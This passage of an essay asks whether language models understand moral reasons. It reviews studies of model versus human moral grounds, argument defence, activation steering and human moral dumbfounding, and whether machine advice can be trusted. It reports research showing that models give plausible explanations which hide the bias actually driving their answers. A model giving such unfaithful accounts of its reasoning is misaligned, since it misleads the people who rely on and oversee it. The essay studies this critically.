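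They also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, paired high-stage reasons with lower-stage choices. This would be more serious, because the stated reasons would not support the choice. But Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. Someone can defend stealing the drug, or refusing to steal it, at any stage, so it is unclear how a choice alone could belong to a lower one.

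*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models' reasons with people's. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short cases drawn from an existing collection, and for 300 of the cases they also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict about 88 or 89 percent of the time.

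Their grounds matched less well. Where respondents could choose several principles, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two respondents shared by the number of different principles they chose between them. If one chose harm and honesty and the other chose harm and respect, the overlap would be one third.

| Principles chosen | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
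|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

People often disagreed with each other about the grounds too, so we can't conclude much from the low overlap between people and models alone. The leading models agreed with each other much more than people did, possibly because they were trained similarly.

People and models differed more systematically in how they classified excuses. In one case, a driver says she does not have to pay a toll because she stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9 percent of the time), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

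The reasons behind a verdict matter because different reasons can lead to different verdicts in the next case. Someone who sees that the theft has nothing to do with the toll will also reject the excuse "I bought this car yesterday," while someone who objected only to the theft might not. Still, the models' answers were not false, since stealing a car is wrong. The human comparison also rests on only five people from a broadly Central European background.

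Neither study can show that a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations gave plausible reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

### Can a model defend its answer?

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, reasoned that an imitator should struggle once someone questions the individual steps of its argument. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer, and proceeded as follows:

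1. The model gives a verdict, with the reasoning that came before it and a justification for the reader.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, using a classification by the philosopher Douglas Walton, who listed critical questions for each type.
3. The model answers those questions.
4. Two judge models assess whether its claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

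If a model argued that the pharmacy should not tell the husband because he might hurt his wife, a questioner might ask how likely that is and whether there is a safer way to help him.

The models did fairly well, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.89 out of 1. Their answers were almost always relevant, and only 2.1 percent of the defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. The judges found some failure in 1 percent of GPT-5.4's defences but in 54.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, mostly because Claude weakened its claims when questioned. Henselmans and colleagues point out that weakening a claim could be a reasonable concession, which their scoring cannot distinguish from evasion.

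They conclude that, at least for these dilemmas, their results disconfirm a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that a model's argument collapses under questioning. But an imitator that has learned from millions of arguments may also have learned to answer objections. A barrister can answer critical questions about a position she does not hold, and her answers would not show how she reached her own view. Researchers could check this by assigning models the opposite verdict and asking the same kinds of questions. If a model defended both verdicts equally well, its score would mainly measure skill in advocacy.

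The experiment gives some reason for this suspicion. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning was available used one type of argument before its verdict and another when justifying it. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8 percent of cases before the verdict to 16 percent afterward. Henselmans and colleagues had only the companies' summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning, and GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so outsiders could not compare it with the model's justifications. The same nine models also failed Libert and colleagues' consistency tests. A model can apparently defend a verdict well and still give a different one when the question is reworded.

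### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look for the causes of an answer inside a model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues examined the activations of 14 openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for five moral themes from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

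To find a direction for loyalty, they took the average activations for scenarios about disloyalty and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

*v* = mean(disloyalty scenarios) − mean(other scenarios)

They then measured how far posts from the discussion site Reddit lay along each direction. In all seven models without further training, posts people had labelled with a theme tended to score higher than posts about ordinary social conventions, though some differences were small. One measure guaranteed only that a labelled post would outscore another slightly more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Further training altered these patterns but did not create them, so the models had apparently learned them from text alone.

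Yu and colleagues also changed a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire, replacing an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. The model endorsed the theme more as α increased, and less when α was negative. Endorsement changed almost linearly with α for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and theme.

This evidence goes further than the other kinds because it shows that something inside the model can change its answers. But a model that distinguishes talk about loyalty from talk about fairness may still be unable to identify when loyalty matters, just as a librarian can shelve books on surgery without being able to operate. Changing the model's answers by pushing an activation in one direction also doesn't show that this direction affects its answers without intervention. In the pharmacy case, researchers would need to find the model's representation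 of the danger from the husband, remove it, and check whether the model then gives him the information while its other answers stay the same.

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz offer a way to interpret such findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat understanding as seeing connections, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a threat, a bruise and a whispered request, under one internal feature.
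- **Understanding the state of the world:** it connects such features to represent a particular situation and keeps track of changes. A small model that had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, its next moves changed to match.
- **Principled understanding:** it finds a general method that links many facts. Small networks trained on a kind of addition first memorised the sums, then developed a procedure that worked for sums they had not seen.

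Yu and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns the first level. Knowing that the woman withdrew her consent yesterday belongs to the second level, and seeing why the danger rules out both the call and the reminder is closer to the third. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model may use several mechanisms at once, so a general procedure can exist alongside shortcuts. If researchers found a mechanism that tracked the danger to the woman, they would still have to show that it determined the answer.

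### Hills's abilities as a test

Hills's six abilities suggest a more direct test, because they concern connections between reasons and verdicts. Existing studies cover some of them:

| Ability | Test item | Studies that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | After reading the manager's explanation, say what would have to change for it to be all right to tell the husband | None directly |
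| Give an explanation | Explain to a trainee why telling him would be wrong | Machidon and colleagues and Kasat and colleagues, in different ways |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told that he would hurt his wife if he knew, decide whether to tell him | Most tests of verdicts, since their cases make the reason obvious |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that he reads messages on the shared telephone, decide whether to send the reminder | Libert and colleagues in part, by changing the stakes and the permissions |
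| Supply the reason for a conclusion | Told not to tell him, find the reason in the file | Henselmans and colleagues in part, since models defend their own verdicts |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told not to send the reminder, find the reason | None directly |

The studies use different cases, so they cannot show whether a model that explains a reason in one case also applies it in another. A better test would follow a single reason through all six items, using cases that do not appear in any training text.

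The test should also include versions of the case in which the reason no longer applies. If the husband never sees the shared telephone, the reminder may be harmless. Suppose testers write ten pairs of cases, each with one safe message and one dangerous one, and give credit only when a model gets both right. A system that rejects everything would judge half the messages correctly but score zero. A system that guesses at random would have a one in four chance of getting each pair right, and less than one chance in a million of getting all ten.

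Someone who agrees with Callahan that full understanding engages the emotions would not accept a perfect score as proof of it. Sliwa would object that a low score does not rule out understanding, because her example Julie, who judges well but cannot say why, would fail half of the items.

### Would people pass?

In the best-known study of people who cannot explain their moral judgments, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said it was wrong, and many mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional harm. When an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, they often gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, sometimes saying that they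 just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

By Haas and colleagues' standard, a student who objects to inbreeding even though the siblings used contraception makes the same kind of mistake as a model that objects to inbreeding in the sperm donation case.

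Critics think the students had better reasons than Haidt allowed. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) found that many people did not believe the siblings would come to no harm. Once the researchers excluded these people, and others who had a further reason for their verdict, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that an act can be wrong because it is risky, even if it turns out well. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still done wrong, and pointing out that nobody was hurt does not refute this. Judging an act by its likely results at the time is a form of the evidence-relative view.

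Cillian McHugh and colleagues reply that people who cite harm in these studies often do not apply the same principle to other cases, which suggests harm was not their real reason. Dumbfounding may therefore be less common than Haidt thought, but it probably does occur.

People can also give reasons for judgments they never made. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked volunteers to rate statements about moral issues, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the volunteers discussed their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which cases were presented influenced even professional philosophers' moral judgments.

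It would therefore be unfair to deny that machines understand just because they sometimes give unfaithful reasons or are affected by the order of a question, because the same standard would disqualify most people. A fairer test would give people and machines the same items and compare how often each fails. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral choices did fit a ranking, and Machidon and colleagues measured how much people agree about grounds, but Henselmans and colleagues made no comparison with people.

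Even if a person and a machine scored equally well, they would not deserve equal trust. Past success is a better guide to how a person will handle the next call than to how a machine will. A widely used model can also make the same mistake in thousands of pharmacies on the same day, while one assistant's mistake affects a single pharmacy. These are reasons to demand more evidence before relying on a machine, but they do not raise the standard for what counts as understanding.

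### What may a listener believe on a machine's word?

The assistant at the counter cannot wait for researchers to settle this. If the system tells her that it would be wrong to speak to the husband, she has to decide whether to believe it. Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's word alone gives her no justification. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, they reason roughly as follows:

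1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, so that others can demand reasons and hold the speaker to account.
2. Only something that can be responsible for its actions can do this.
3. Machines cannot be responsible for their actions.
4. So machines do not really assert anything, and their output can justify a belief only if some person takes responsibility for it.

A responsibility gap arises when nobody takes responsibility for a system's advice. The developer may say that the system only offers suggestions, and a pharmacist who used it may say that she relied on the developer.

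Reliabilists can reply that knowledge does not require responsibility. Nobody can hold a thermometer responsible, but people learn the temperature from it because it is usually right. Even if a machine's output is not testimony, it may be evidence in the same way. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that people trust thermometers because manufacturers and scientists vouch for them. That is often how we find out that an instrument is reliable, but we could also come to trust an accurate thermometer of unknown origin from its record alone.

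Such a record is harder to establish for moral answers because checking them takes moral judgment, as McGrath found with human advisers. Reviewers can start with cases on which careful people agree. If pharmacists examine 300 randomly chosen calls and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the system makes mistakes in less than about 1 percent of such calls. That could still mean nearly ten mistakes in a month of a thousand calls. The result covers only calls like those in the sample and mistakes that the reviewers can recognise. Libert and colleagues' experiment shows how much a change of wording can matter.

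When advice includes reasons, the assistant can evaluate them. Suppose the system's advice is, "Don't tell him. She asked us last month to use plain bags and not to post anything to the house." The assistant can check the file. She may have information the system lacks, such as that the woman was hiding a birthday present. She can also consider whether these facts suggest danger. If they do, she has her own grounds for refusing, and like the listener in Boyd's cases who already grasps closely related reasons, she may come to understand why the refusal is right.

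A listener can check the reasons a system gives for its verdict even if those reasons had nothing to do with how the system reached it. An argument is equally good whether it comes from an imitator or an expert, so the facsimile problem matters much less when the listener can check the reasons than when she has only a verdict.

The assistant still depends on the system to mention the facts that matter. Its reasons may all be true and still omit the decisive fact, such as a paramedic's call an hour earlier. Good arguments can also be hard to distinguish from persuasive ones, and Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that the most advanced systems are now more persuasive than expert human debaters. If the assistant is too inexperienced or too busy to assess the reasons, she is again relying on the system's record. It then matters whether the pharmacist who installed the system has checked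 that record and is prepared to answer for it.
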